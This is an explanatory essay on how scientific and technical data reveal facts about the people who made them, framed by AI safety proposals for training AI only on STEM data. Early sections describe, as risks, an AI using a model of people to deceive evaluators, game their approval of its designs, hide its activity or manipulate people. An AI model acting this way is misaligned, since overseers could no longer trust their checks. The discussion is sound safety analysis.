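# How scientific and technical data reveal facts about humans

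## AI without models of people, and why its data still describe them

A domain-restricted AI is an AI system that its developers train only on a chosen field, such as mathematics, engineering or computer code, so that it lacks knowledge of anything outside that field. Developers train today's large general systems on enormous collections of internet text, much of it about people. From such text a system acquires what AI safety researchers call a human model, meaning whatever inside the system lets it predict what people think, want or do. Training a system only on theorems and circuit diagrams is intended to keep it from acquiring such a model, but people wrote the theorems and drew the diagrams, so the data still contain some information about those people.

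### Why some researchers want to leave people out

The main appeal of an AI without models of people is that it should be worse at deception, since misleading someone requires some idea of what that person will notice, believe and let pass. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of an AI that designs the mass transit system of a new city. Engineers first run the AI on fake city data, and the designs look good to them. If the AI has no human model, this is fair evidence that the designs are good, because the AI had no way to aim for the engineers' approval. If it does have one, the designs may look good because the AI used what it knows about human approval, so the engineers' inspection is no longer an independent check. The paper compares this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material.

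They also worry that a good psychological model of the people involved makes it easier to hack into secure systems, hide activity and manipulate people, and that a programming error in a system with such a model could have worse results than the same error in a system that only solves puzzles. They do not offer these arguments as decisive, and they concede that it is unclear how to put a system without human models to good use, since most information about useful behaviour comes from human preferences.

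*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a training plan of this kind called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model purely on abstract STEM problems and use transparency tools (techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings) to check that it isn't reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. Hubinger expects that such a model could still be very valuable, since applying it to protein folding or nanotechnology alone might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI.

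Hubinger lists weak points in the plan. A model that considers only its sandbox might still build other models that consider the world outside it. Many safety researchers most want an early advanced AI to help align later ones with human wishes, but the restriction rules this out because the work involves thinking about humans. STEM AI could therefore make powerful systems easier to build without making them any safer.

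Other proposals restrict an AI's agency instead of its knowledge, or withhold less knowledge. The "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) would explain the world from observations without acting in it, with no limit on the subjects it learns about. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers withholding only some facts about people and the training process, so that a model cannot easily predict what a human would say and falls back on answering honestly. Withholding knowledge is already feasible for some subjects. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed material on weapons of mass destruction before training.

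### Traces of the makers

Kumar and Garrabrant doubt that anyone can keep people out of the data completely. In discussing implicit human models, they argue that even tasks which seem independent of people reveal at least a little about the human motives behind them. The transit problem clearly does, since it concerns a system for people to ride. Less obviously, abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. Kumar and Garrabrant don't work through an example, but suppose the designers kept only puzzles that a person can solve within an hour. The number of steps, and the number of things a solver must hold in mind at once, would then reflect human memory and patience, although no puzzle mentions a human.

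A trace, in this sense, is a feature of data that would be different if its makers or their society were different. That a proof is valid is no trace, because any competent makers would have produced a valid proof. The choice of letters for its variables is one. Leakage is the passage of knowledge about people into a system through data that nobody meant as a description of people. (The philosopher David Chalmers raised the same problem for AI systems confined to simulated worlds, under the name of information leaking in.)

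*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which Kumar and Garrabrant cite, presents an algorithm that infers a person's preferences from the traces they leave in a toy setting. Alice has been moving around a room with a vase in the middle. A robot then arrives with instructions to reach a purple door but none about vases. The algorithm simulates how Alice would have behaved under each set of preferences she might have had, and it favours those that make the present state of the room likely. The vase is likely to be intact mainly if Alice minded breaking it, so the robot goes around it.

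The method failed when the state of the room didn't clearly show what Alice wanted. When the researchers put the vase somewhere Alice had no reason to go, it would have survived whatever she wanted. Its being intact was therefore no longer evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke it. In another room, with a toy train and some batteries, the robot inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the two preferences would have left the room looking nearly the same. The researchers also had to give the robot full knowledge of how its world changes and a hand-made list of the features that might matter. Shah and colleagues point out that without that knowledge, it is hard to tell whether a person produced a given feature at all.

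### Measuring a trace in bits

Information theory can put a number on how much data reveal. Let H be some fact about humans that a reasoner does not know, and let X be the data. The reasoner's uncertainty about H is its entropy, which by an unlucky convention also takes the letter H and appears as H(H). A fact with two equally likely answers has an entropy of one bit. H(H|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after the reasoner has seen the data. Mutual information is the difference between the two, or the average number of bits that the data tell the reasoner about the fact:

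I(H;X) = H(H) − H(H|X)

It is zero exactly when the fact and the data are statistically independent.

For example, a software project's records may show the weekday of every code change. A reasoner wants to know whether the programmers take their weekly rest on Friday or Sunday, and initially gives each answer a probability of one half, so H(H) is 1 bit. The frequencies in this table are invented and represent what the reasoner already knows about how people work.

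| | Changes on Friday | Changes on Sunday | Changes on the other five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors rest on Friday | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Authors rest on Sunday | 18% | 2% | 80% |

Four in five changes fall on the other days and leave the reasoner with 1 bit of uncertainty. A Sunday change is nine times as likely to come from authors who rest on Friday as from authors who rest on Sunday, so it raises the probability of Friday rest from 50% to 90% and leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. A Friday change does the same for Sunday rest. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.469 = 0.894 bits, so I(H;X) is 0.106 bits per change.

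A tenth of a bit is very little, but the evidence from many changes adds up. If the changes are independent of one another once the day of rest is fixed, twenty changes, with three on Sundays and one on a Friday, put the odds at 9², or 81 to 1, in favour of Friday rest. A typical hundred changes from such a project would include eighteen on Sundays and two on Fridays, which would put the odds at 9¹⁶ to 1, close to two quadrillion to 1. The total information still cannot exceed one bit, because identifying the day of rest takes only one bit.

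### The ceiling on inference

No reasoner, however clever, can get more than 0.106 bits on average about the day of rest from a single change in this example. This follows from the data processing inequality. Write g(X) for whatever a reasoner computes from the data, whether a summary, a theory or the weights of a neural network. Then

I(H;g(X)) ≤ I(H;X)

X and g(X) together hold exactly as much information about H as X alone, because anyone who has X can compute g(X). They also hold at least as much as g(X) alone, because an extra observation cannot increase uncertainty on average. So g(X) holds no more information about H than X does. This is also true if g uses random numbers, provided those numbers have no connection of their own with H.

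Losing information is much easier. If someone replaces the weekday with a label that records only whether it was a Sunday, the information drops from 0.106 bits to 0.058. If the label records only whether the change fell on one of the two disputed days, not which one, the information drops to zero, and no later processing of the labels restores it.

The inequality limits what a reasoner can learn from the data alone, but prior knowledge can make the same data more informative. For example, a reasoner trying to tell whether some programmers rest on Friday or Sunday might expect their habits to change on that day without knowing whether they write less code then or, as hobbyists might, write most of it. If it thinks the two equally likely, code changes made on Sunday fit both days of rest equally well, and a thousand of them leave it at 50% despite the strong weekly pattern. Learning that these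 programmers work less on their day of rest favours neither day by itself, but combined with the same thousand changes it makes the reasoner nearly certain. If K stands for prior knowledge, the ceiling is therefore I(H;X,K), the information that the data and prior knowledge give together, which can exceed the sum of what each gives separately.

*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) makes the same point about privacy. Suppose a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and someone knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can work out her exact height, which neither the database nor the side information reveals alone. Dwork and Naor proved that, under some technical conditions, for any database useful enough to teach its readers something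 new, there is some harmless piece of side information that turns access to the database into a privacy breach. They call the adversary in the proof arguably contrived, and the theorem concerns individuals' secrets, so it does not show that every technical corpus reveals facts about its makers. It does suggest that nobody can certify a corpus as uninformative about people without considering what its reader already knows. A domain-restricted AI starts with little side information, which reduces the risk, but a large corpus can contain both the statistics and the side information needed to infer facts about people from them.

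Computing power also matters, because the inequality doesn't account for how hard g is to compute. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the standard measure, the messages contain much information about the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns almost nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues therefore calculate uncertainty using only the predictors available to a given reader. Usable information in this sense can increase with processing, as it does when the messages are decrypted.

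*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes the point further with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules alone, without human games. Classical information theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training method both have short descriptions. Finzi and colleagues think this is clearly wrong, and they propose a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

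A strong reasoner is a hypothetical system that draws far more from given evidence than any person could. It might learn a good deal about the people who made a corpus, even if today's models learn nothing about them from the same data. But computation can only work out what follows from the evidence a system already has. AlphaZero could play itself forever without discovering which day its programmers rest, because the rules of the game are the same whichever day it is.

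### Four levels of knowledge about people

"Knowing about people" covers very different things, and a corpus may give away some of them and not others. Four levels are worth separating:

1. That makers exist, so that something with purposes produced or selected the data.
2. What the makers' bodies and senses are like, for instance their size, their need for sleep and the colours they can see.
3. How their minds and societies work in general: that they forget things, divide up labour, bargain and deceive.
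4. Particular languages, institutions and persons, such as English, a patent office or the engineer who wrote a certain file.

In the project with the weekly pattern, a seven-day rhythm that nothing in the code requires is evidence of makers (level 1). If the records also give the hour, a long daily gap hints at sleep (level 2). A day off that all the contributors share suggests a society that coordinates its rest (level 3), and that the day is Friday is a fact about particular communities (level 4). A reasoner need not reach the levels in order. For example, a system with no concept of a body can learn a person's name from a signature in a comment.

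The levels also differ in how dangerous the knowledge is. A system at level 1 has learned only that there may be people it could mislead. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about a psychological model that lets a system predict people's mistakes and the loopholes they overlook. Such a model belongs to level 3, and level 4 knowledge would help the system use it on a particular person.

The levels also differ in where the knowledge can come from. Some of levels 2 and 3 may follow from general laws, since physics limits what any builder's body can be like, and any large group of builders has to divide its work. A strong reasoner might get partway to such conclusions from a small amount of data. Level 4 consists almost entirely of facts that could have been different if history had gone differently. A reasoner can reach these only if they left traces in the data or were part of its prior knowledge.

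## What source code records about its authors and users

A code repository stores a software project's program files and a history of every change to them. It can contain facts about people from all four levels, and many are easy to see because programmers write for one another as well as for machines. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, does not use the comments, the meanings of variable names or the change history.

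### The layers of a repository

Comments are notes that programmers leave in code, and they can be about anything. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) publishes the time zone database, which computers use to convert universal time into local time. Comments in IANA's *tzdb data for North and Central America and environs* record that a 1921 law put all of Texas in the central time zone and that El Paso ignored it for decades, until the federal government gave in and changed the law. They also describe a public clock in 1950s Nashville with two faces an hour apart. The two newspapers that shared the building, one liberal and one conservative, disagreed about daylight saving. The file would give a system trained on it evidence of local defiance and party quarrels as well as clock settings.

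The names of variables and functions are mostly words or abbreviations in a human language, usually English. A program would run just as well if its `send_invoice` function were called `f17`, so the original name is there only for readers, and it shows that people send invoices. Names can also preserve mistakes. Web browsers still send a header spelled "Referer" because its designers misspelled the word in the 1990s and too much software came to depend on it. In 2020 GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, changed the default name of a project's principal branch from "master" to "main" because "master" is associated with slavery. A branch's name is therefore weak evidence of when the project began and of the politics of that time.

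Change logs identify people directly. When Paeps (2026) updated the FreeBSD operating system's time zone data in *contrib/tzdata*, the log recorded the author's name and email address, the time to the second, the name of the colleague who added the change a day and a half later, and who had approved it. Even this one entry shows that programmers divide up their work and check each other's changes.

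Many logs also record the offset of the author's clock from universal time. The July 2026 release of the time zone database, as IANA announced it, corresponds to a change stamped 10:23 a.m., seven hours behind universal time. That narrows the location to places with this offset in July. If the author's winter stamps were eight hours behind, the author would evidently be following a daylight saving rule, and the database lists the places that have it. This is a small case of the side-information problem that Dwork and Naor described. The FreeBSD entry gives its times in universal time, which removes this clue, but a long series of entries would still show the author's daily rhythm.

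A program needs its constants and rules to work, whereas developers could delete its comments and logs without breaking anything. A British payroll program has to contain the income at which tax begins and the higher rates on larger incomes. A reader could infer from these numbers that an authority takes a share of people's earnings, and a larger share from those who earn more. A shop's check that a buyer of alcohol is at least 18 contains a legal boundary between children and adults. The American version uses 21, which suggests that the boundary is a matter of choice as well as biology. A registration form that requires a first name and a surname doesn't fit the many Indonesians who have only one name, so it is better evidence about its designers than about everyone who will fill it in. Most such facts belong to level 4.

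Interface code contains assumptions about users' senses. Widely used web accessibility guidelines specify a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background, captions for recorded speech, and no more than three flashes a second. A program that checks pages against these guidelines is evidence that users see and hear, that some see or hear poorly, and that flashing light can harm a few.

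A typical login page hides a password as the user types it, asks for a new password twice, rejects popular choices such as "123456", locks the account after several wrong guesses and offers a way to reset a forgotten password. These features make sense only if users mistype, forget, choose lazily and sometimes pretend to be someone else. Spam filters and fraud checks contain much more evidence of such behaviour. Of all the layers, this one bears most directly on Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about deception, because it catalogues human weaknesses and the countermeasures people have devised. It is also hard to leave out if the aim is an AI that writes secure software.

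### The time zone database without its comments

The time zone database shows how much information remains when someone removes the parts written for human readers. A typical line is `Rule US 1942 only - Feb 9 2:00 1:00 W`. It means that clocks under the "US" rules went forward one hour at 2:00 on 9 February, in 1942 only. The W goes into abbreviations such as EWT, for Eastern War Time.

The table below shows only the dates, times and offsets from six entries. They come from the North American file and IANA's *tzdb data for Africa and environs*, except for the last row, which comes from a 2012 copy of the data in OpenJDK, the open-source version of the Java programming platform.

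| Bare entry | What a reader could still work out | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 4 h 56 min 2 s behind universal time until 18 November 1883, then exactly 5 h behind | The place's longitude, and a switch from local sun time to a shared standard | New York, and the railway managers who arranged the switch |
| One hour forward on 9 February 1942, back on 30 September 1945 | Something overrode the seasonal pattern for three full winters | The Second World War |
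| One hour forward on 6 January 1974, although late April had been usual | Another exception, which lasted two years | The oil shortage and the law that responded to it |
| 2019 to 2026: one hour back for five or six weeks a year, about eleven days earlier each year | A custom that follows the moon | Morocco, Ramadan and fasting |
| Since 2023: forward as the last Friday of April begins, back at midnight after the last Thursday of October | A week that may turn on Friday instead of Sunday | Egypt and its religion |
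| From 10 h behind to 14 h ahead at the end of 29 December 2011 | A calendar day that never happened there | Samoa, and its trade with Australia and New Zealand |

The longitude in the first row can be calculated with one multiplication. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a sun clock 4 h 56 min 2 s behind Greenwich is at about 74.0° west, the longitude of New York's City Hall. Deleting the place names but leaving these offsets would therefore hide very little. The season of daylight saving also shows the hemisphere. Mauritius put its clocks forward in October 2008 and back in March 2009, as expected south of the equator.

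In the Moroccan entries, the clocks go back eight times, at intervals that average 354 days, close to the 354.4 days of twelve lunar months. A reasoner with only the clock rules could find this period but would have no reason to link it to the moon. If it also knew the moon's period from an astronomy text, it would probably make the connection. It still couldn't infer the fasting, which appears only in comments. One contributor explains a similar Egyptian rule as a way to make fasting easier by moving working hours out of the daytime heat. Another asks that the Moroccan change not fall on the two days off after Ramadan, when people visit their families for big lunches.

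A reader who knows that governments prefer to change the clocks when few people are at work could guess from the Friday changes that Egypt's day of rest is Friday. Without that knowledge, the reader could learn from the entry only that two places treat different days of the week as special.

It isn't always clear what counts as a comment. On 14 August 1945, the day of Japan's surrender, the letter in the American rules changes from W to P, for "Peace", although the clocks don't change. Software needs the letters to print old times correctly, so a script that deletes comments would leave them in. The place names also reflect decisions about people. The guidelines that Debian, another operating system, distributes with the database call for mainstream English spellings and prefer cities to countries, partly so that the names outlast political changes. They exclude uninhabited places such as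 the North Pole, on the grounds that local time is not defined there.

Someone who read only the rules, without the comments, could also draw false conclusions. According to comments in the African file, its format cannot properly record a common Ethiopian way of telling the time by the sun, so the absence of a custom from the data is weak evidence that nobody has it. The database also contains guesses. Until June 2026 it listed Morocco's clock changes for every Ramadan up to 2087, which a maintainer, Paul Eggert, had calculated with a short program. Eggert noted that Morocco would quite possibly change the rules before the list ran out.

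On 25 June 2026, Morocco's government adopted a decree to return the country to GMT that September. Moutawakil (2026), in *Le Maroc rétablit l'heure GMT à partir du 20 septembre*, reported that ministers were responding to citizens' complaints about the extra hour. The same day, the patch proposed in IANA's *Morocco goes to plain UTC on 2026-09-20* deleted sixty years of predicted clock changes, leaving Palestine as the only place in the database whose clock changes follow the Islamic calendar. The clocks went back on schedule, according to Oeil d'Afrique's *Heure GMT au Maroc* (2026). A system trained on the older file would still expect a change on 7 February 2027, however well it reasoned, because the file's rules gave no sign of the complaints.

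### Identifying programmers by their style

Code with no comments and no revealing constants may still show who wrote it. Code stylometry measures individual writing style in programs, usually to match a piece of code with one of a known set of programmers. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts the features researchers use into lexical, syntactic, structural and semantic categories. Some are simple counts, such as how often a programmer uses a given keyword, indents with tabs instead of spaces, or puts an opening bracket on its own line.

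A program's syntax tree represents its grammar as a branching diagram in which each node is one construct, such as a loop, a comparison or an assignment. If one programmer adds up a list with a loop and another uses a function that calls itself, their trees will differ even if an automatic formatter has given the two files the same layout.

Aylin Caliskan-Islam and colleagues set the pattern for later work with their 2015 paper *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*. They used solutions from Google Code Jam, a programming contest where everyone attempts the same problems, so that they would not mistake differences in task for differences in style. They converted each file into a long list of numbers describing its layout, words and syntax tree, then trained a random forest on the lists. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which learns its own series of yes-or-no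 questions from a random portion of the data. The trees then vote on the author. The forest identified the right programmer 98% of the time among 250 candidates and 94% among 1,600.

Identifying one of 1,600 equally likely people takes 10.6 bits of information. By Fano's inequality, a 94% success rate implies that a reader who already had samples of everyone's work got at least 9.7 of those bits from the code.

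Programmers can be identified from compiled code, even though compilation removes the layout, the comments and most of the names. In a follow-up, *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan and colleagues ran compiled programs through a decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code, and took features from both the reconstruction and the machine instructions. They identified the author 96% of the time among 100 programmers and 83% of the time among 600. A compiler has to preserve what a program does, and it evidently also preserves much of how the programmer organised the work. Accuracy is generally lower than with source code because compilers add variation of their own, but *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) describes it as still far above chance. *Git Blame Who?* (2017) extended attribution to small, incomplete fragments of code, which are closer to the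 entries in a change log.

Contest entries are in some ways easy to attribute, because each has a single author and no colleague has edited it. People can also disguise their style. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) cites work by Brennan and Greenstadt, who found that authorship recognition could become drastically less accurate when people hid their own style or imitated someone else's.

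An authorship match between two source files shows that they have the same author, but it doesn't reveal that author's name, age or nationality. If one of the matching files has a signature, however, a reader can attach the name to all the others. A process that removes signatures but misses a few may therefore expose far more files than it missed.

### Habit and grammar

Programmers differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart, yet most code is very repetitive. Abram Hindle and colleagues called this "the naturalness of software" in a 2012 paper. They proposed that most real programs are simple and repetitive, much like everyday speech, because people write them partly to communicate with other people. To test this, they trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it by counting what followed those words in a large corpus. They also built an n-gram model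 into a code editor. It saved up to 61% of keystrokes compared with the editor's own suggestions, according to *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021).

*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found that code is far more predictable than English. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model has to choose among, was about 8 to 16 times higher for English than for code, a difference of 3 to 4 bits per word.

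Some of the predictability of code must come from grammar. Programmers have to close every bracket they open, so a model that predicts the closing bracket has learned something about the programming language but nothing about the programmer. *Bringing Structure to Naturalness* (2025) summarises work by Rahman and colleagues, who found that such syntax tokens account for much of the predictability, and that code without them is less predictable than earlier work had claimed.

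The 2018 study nevertheless concluded that grammar is not the whole explanation. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that when the 2018 researchers removed the syntax markers, the gap between code and English grew to between 4 and 8 bits, depending on the model. The two findings are compatible if removing English's grammatical words reduces its predictability more than removing syntax markers reduces that of code. The 2018 study also found similar repetitiveness in technical prose and in the writing of language learners. This fits the idea that people fall back on familiar phrases when writing is hard, although the researchers did not consider it conclusive.

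The most direct evidence for habit comes from the 2019 study. Its researchers rewrote expressions without changing their meaning, for instance by swapping the two sides of a sum, and found that the new versions were generally less predictable than what programmers had written. They also asked people which versions they preferred, and the answers tended to agree with the model's scores.

A computer gets the same result from `i + 1` as from `1 + i`, so if programmers nearly always write the first, the reason lies with the programmers. From code alone, a strong reasoner could work out that the two are equivalent and ask why one is so rare. The rarity would be evidence that programmers prefer what is familiar. It is less clear whether the reasoner could infer anything about human memory, since a preference for the familiar could also come from imitation or from how schools teach programming.

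### Code written by AI

AI models now write a good deal of code, and classifiers can often identify which model wrote it. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, collected 50,000 programs from 20 language models and trained classifiers to tell which model had written each. The best was right 95.8% of the time among five models and 88.5% among all twenty, where guessing would give 5%. It remained effective after the researchers removed comments and scrambled names. *AICD Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors of AI-written code, includes a task in which detectors identify only the family of models, on the grounds that individual models are becoming too numerous to tell apart.

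These signatures belong to the models. A classifier's accuracy at telling two models apart doesn't measure how much of human programmers' style they inherited, because it can separate them perfectly whether they inherited much or little. By the data processing inequality, if a model's training data are its only source of information about people, the code it writes cannot reveal more about them than those data did. In practice, the code also depends on what somebody asked for, which tests it had to pass and what a reviewer corrected, and each of these adds new information about people.

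When AI writes the code, traces of individual programmers probably fade most, because one model's style replaces those of its many users. The weekly pattern in the change logs may also fade, since an AI agent can run every day, though the people who give it work still need days off. English names and comments are likely to persist, because the model was trained on code that had them. Tax rates, age checks and password rules have to stay, because the program would be useless to its users without them. A developer who trained a model only on AI-written code would therefore lose much of what identifies particular programmers but keep most of what shows how people in general forget, cheat and organise themselves. This general information is closer to the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep out.

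## Human bodies and habits in units, standards and designed objects

Even engineering data that contain no code use units, and one of the seven base units of the International System of Units (SI), the candela, depends on the human eye. It measures how bright a light source is in a given direction. *Standards for the SI Base Units*, from Japan's national metrology institute (NMIJ), describes it as the system's only psychophysical quantity, one that relates a physical cause to a sensation. The earliest standard for it was a candle, followed by a gas lamp and then glowing platinum.

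### The candela

The present definition of the candela has been essentially the same since 1979 and uses light of a single frequency, 540 THz, which looks yellowish green. One watt of this light counts as 683 lumens, and a source has an intensity of one candela where it emits one lumen per steradian, a unit of solid angle. This reveals little about people. A reader could tell that the makers singled out one frequency, but not why. The number 683 only kept the new unit the same size as the old one.

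The eye comes in as soon as a source emits any other frequency. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the candela* (2021), the official guide from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, gives the calculation. Take the power Φ(λ) at each wavelength, multiply it by V(λ), the relative sensitivity of an average human eye at that wavelength, add up the results and multiply by 683:

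lumens = 683 × ∫ Φ(λ) V(λ) dλ

V(λ) is a table of 471 numbers, one for each nanometre from 360 to 830, with a peak of 1 at 555 nm. A watt of light at the peak gives 683 lumens, a watt of deep red at 650 nm gives 73, and a watt of infrared at 900 nm gives none. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) maintains the table and publishes a second curve, for eyes adapted to the dark, that peaks at a shorter wavelength. Anyone with both curves could infer that the eye has more than one kind of detector and relies on different ones by day and by night.

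The CIE adopted V(λ) in 1924. Measuring it was hard because most people cannot reliably judge whether a red light is as bright as a green one. In *Visibility of Radiant Energy*, Gibson and Tyndall avoided this problem by having 52 observers compare each wavelength with one so close that the two hues looked nearly the same. They then multiplied the brightness ratios step by step to get the curve for the whole spectrum. Their study and earlier ones together provided evidence from more than 250 observers.

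The curve still underestimates the eye's response to blue, as the CIE acknowledges. The vision scientist Andrew Stockman considers the choice made in 1924 a mistake that continues to cause problems in the field. A system that learned about eyes only from V(λ) would learn the same error, because the table contains no evidence of it.

### The standard observer

In 1931 the CIE adopted a "standard observer" for colour, a set of three curves that can be used to calculate which lights look alike to an average person. The data came from W. D. Wright and John Guild, who worked separately in and near London in the 1920s. Broadbent, in *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard*, reconstructed how the curves were calculated from their measurements.

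Each observer looked at a patch of light about 2° across, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. One half showed light of a single wavelength, and the other showed a mixture of red, green and blue light. The observer adjusted the amounts of the three lights until the halves looked the same. For most wavelengths no mixture matched, so the observer had to add a little of one of the three lights to the opposite half, and the experimenter recorded that amount as negative.

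Wright tested ten people and Guild seven. They used different red, green and blue lights, but once each man had converted his results to the same standard three, the two sets were almost identical, so Guild averaged them. The observers agreed much less about white. The share of red that Wright's observers needed to match a standard white ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, because people differ in how much yellow pigment covers the centre of the retina. Guild had measured only 36 wavelengths and filled in the others on graphs. Nobody published the full details of the smoothing, and Broadbent attributes this omission to haste before the CIE's 1931 meeting.

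The CIE then recombined the three curves into a more convenient set, called x̄, ȳ and z̄. None of the new curves has negative values, which helped people who did their sums by hand or slide rule, and ȳ is identical to V(λ). Three numbers then describe the colour of a light with spectrum S(λ):

X = ∫ S(λ) x̄(λ) dλ,  Y = ∫ S(λ) ȳ(λ) dλ,  Z = ∫ S(λ) z̄(λ) dλ

Two lights with the same X, Y and Z look the same to the standard observer, however much their spectra differ. This is why a screen can imitate the yellow of a lemon with only red and green light.

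Most later colour spaces (systems for writing colours as numbers) start from X, Y and Z. sRGB, the usual one for images on the web, defines its red, green and blue by their positions in the 1931 system. Ordinary image files therefore still depend on matches that seventeen people made about a century ago. ISO/CIE's *Colorimetry* (2019) keeps the 1931 curves for colour patches that span about 1° to 4° of the visual field and specifies a second set for larger ones. *A roadmap toward basing CIE colorimetry on cone fundamentals* (Whitehead, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) sets out how the CIE could rebuild the system on the measured sensitivities of the eye's cone cells, and recommends a global study of how those cells differ from person to person.

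### Standards that state facts and standards that only fit

A doorway is weaker evidence about people than the standard observer, which is a measurement of them, because a doorway only has to fit its users. A doorway 2 m high and 80 cm wide suits human adults, but it would also suit users half that height who often move large furniture. The doorway alone therefore shows little more than a rough upper limit on its users' size.

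Most sound meters report A-weighted decibels, for which the meter subtracts about 19 decibels from a tone at 100 Hz and adds about one at 2,500 Hz. In the 1930s, listeners judged the loudness of quiet tones at different pitches, and the corrections roughly follow their judgments. A table of the corrections therefore shows that people hear low notes poorly.

The sievert, a unit of radiation dose, combines measurement with judgment. To calculate a whole-body dose, specialists take the energy that radiation deposits in each organ, adjust it for the type of radiation, multiply it by a weight for that organ and add up the results. The weights that the International Commission on Radiological Protection published in 2007 include 0.12 for the lungs, stomach and colon, 0.04 for the liver and thyroid, and 0.01 for the skin and brain. They roughly rank the organs by how much harm radiation does through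 each, but they also depend on how bad the commission considers a cancer that the patient survives and how it counts harm to descendants. When the commission reassessed the weights in 2007, it lowered the one for the ovaries and testes from 0.20 to 0.08.

Thermal comfort standards measure body heat in mets and clothing insulation in clos. One met is the heat that a person sitting still gives off, 58.2 watts per square metre of skin, and one clo is roughly the insulation of a business suit. The usual formula predicts that at least 5% of people will be dissatisfied at any temperature, which reflects their disagreement about what is comfortable. Body-size tables for workplaces need even less interpretation, since they list heights, reaches and widths by percentile. A designer can use them to put a shelf within reach of a short woman and leave legroom for a tall man.

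Stairs are harder to classify. In the seventeenth century the French architect François Blondel proposed that twice the height of a step plus its depth should equal a walking pace. Modern stairs come close. Steps 17 cm high and 29 cm deep give 63 cm, a fair estimate of a human pace. But only someone who already knew the rule, or could work out the mechanics of climbing on two legs, would think to calculate it.

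Objects that merely fit people are more informative in combination, as many code changes were in the day-of-rest example. A great many bodies could use a 2 m doorway, but far fewer could also sit comfortably on a chair 45 cm high, turn a handle 1 m from the floor and type on keys 19 mm apart.

### What JPEG and MP3 leave out

JPEG, a common format for photographs, saves space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. The software separates brightness from colour and cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 samples. It then describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from a flat patch to fine stripes and checks, and records the strength of each pattern as a number called a coefficient. Finally, it divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, and this rounding causes almost all the loss. To show the picture, a decoder multiplies the whole numbers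 by the same step sizes.

CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), the JPEG standard, includes two example tables of step sizes based on experiments on what viewers could see. Programmers are free to use others, but these are still in circulation, for example in *jpegquanttables.c*, part of the widely used video program FFmpeg. Here is the top row of the brightness table, which covers the flat patch and seven sets of upright stripes. The last line shows what happens to a coefficient of 19.

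| Light-dark cycles across the block | 0 (flat) | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 | 2½ | 3 | 3½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| A coefficient of 19 becomes | 16 | 22 | 20 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At one cycle, the step is 10. Dividing 19 by 10 gives 1.9, which rounds to 2 and is restored as 20. At three cycles, the step is 51. Dividing 19 by 51 gives 0.37, which rounds to zero, so the stripes vanish. Watson points out in *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images* that the error can be at most half the step. A large step therefore indicates a pattern in which people overlook large errors.

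The drop from 16 to 11 in the row comes almost entirely from arithmetic, not from the eye, because the same change in brightness produces a coefficient √2 times as large for a flat patch as for stripes. The seven sets of stripes share one scaling, so their steps are comparable. These steps range from 10 to 61, which implies that the finest stripes need about six times as much contrast as the most visible ones before anyone notices them.

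How fine those stripes look depends on where the viewer sits. Ahumada, Watson and Peterson, researchers at NASA and IBM who worked on choosing such tables for any display, give a formula. Let m and n be the pattern's column and row in the table, counted from zero, and let Wx and Wy be the width and height of a pixel in degrees of the viewer's visual field. The number of cycles per degree is

f = (1/16) √((m/Wx)² + (n/Wy)²)

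On a display with pixels 0.028° apart, the most visible stripes in the row (m = 2, n = 0) have 4.5 cycles per degree and the finest (m = 7) have 15.6. For a viewer twice as far away, both figures double. The JPEG tables don't specify a viewing distance, so they show how the eye's sensitivity varies from coarse stripes to fine ones, but not how many cycles per degree those stripes have.

The top row of the colour table is 17, 18, 24, 47 and then 99 four times. The steps grow much sooner than those for brightness because people see fine detail less well in colour. The number 99 fills 51 of the table's 64 places, so it is presumably a chosen ceiling rather than a measured threshold.

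Even the brightness table only approximates what people can see. CCITT notes that the picture usually becomes nearly indistinguishable from the original only when the steps are halved. Watson adds that bright backgrounds and strong patterns hide errors, so the limits of what people can see vary across a picture. The quality setting in many programs multiplies the whole table by one number, so the ratios between steps stay the same, apart from rounding.

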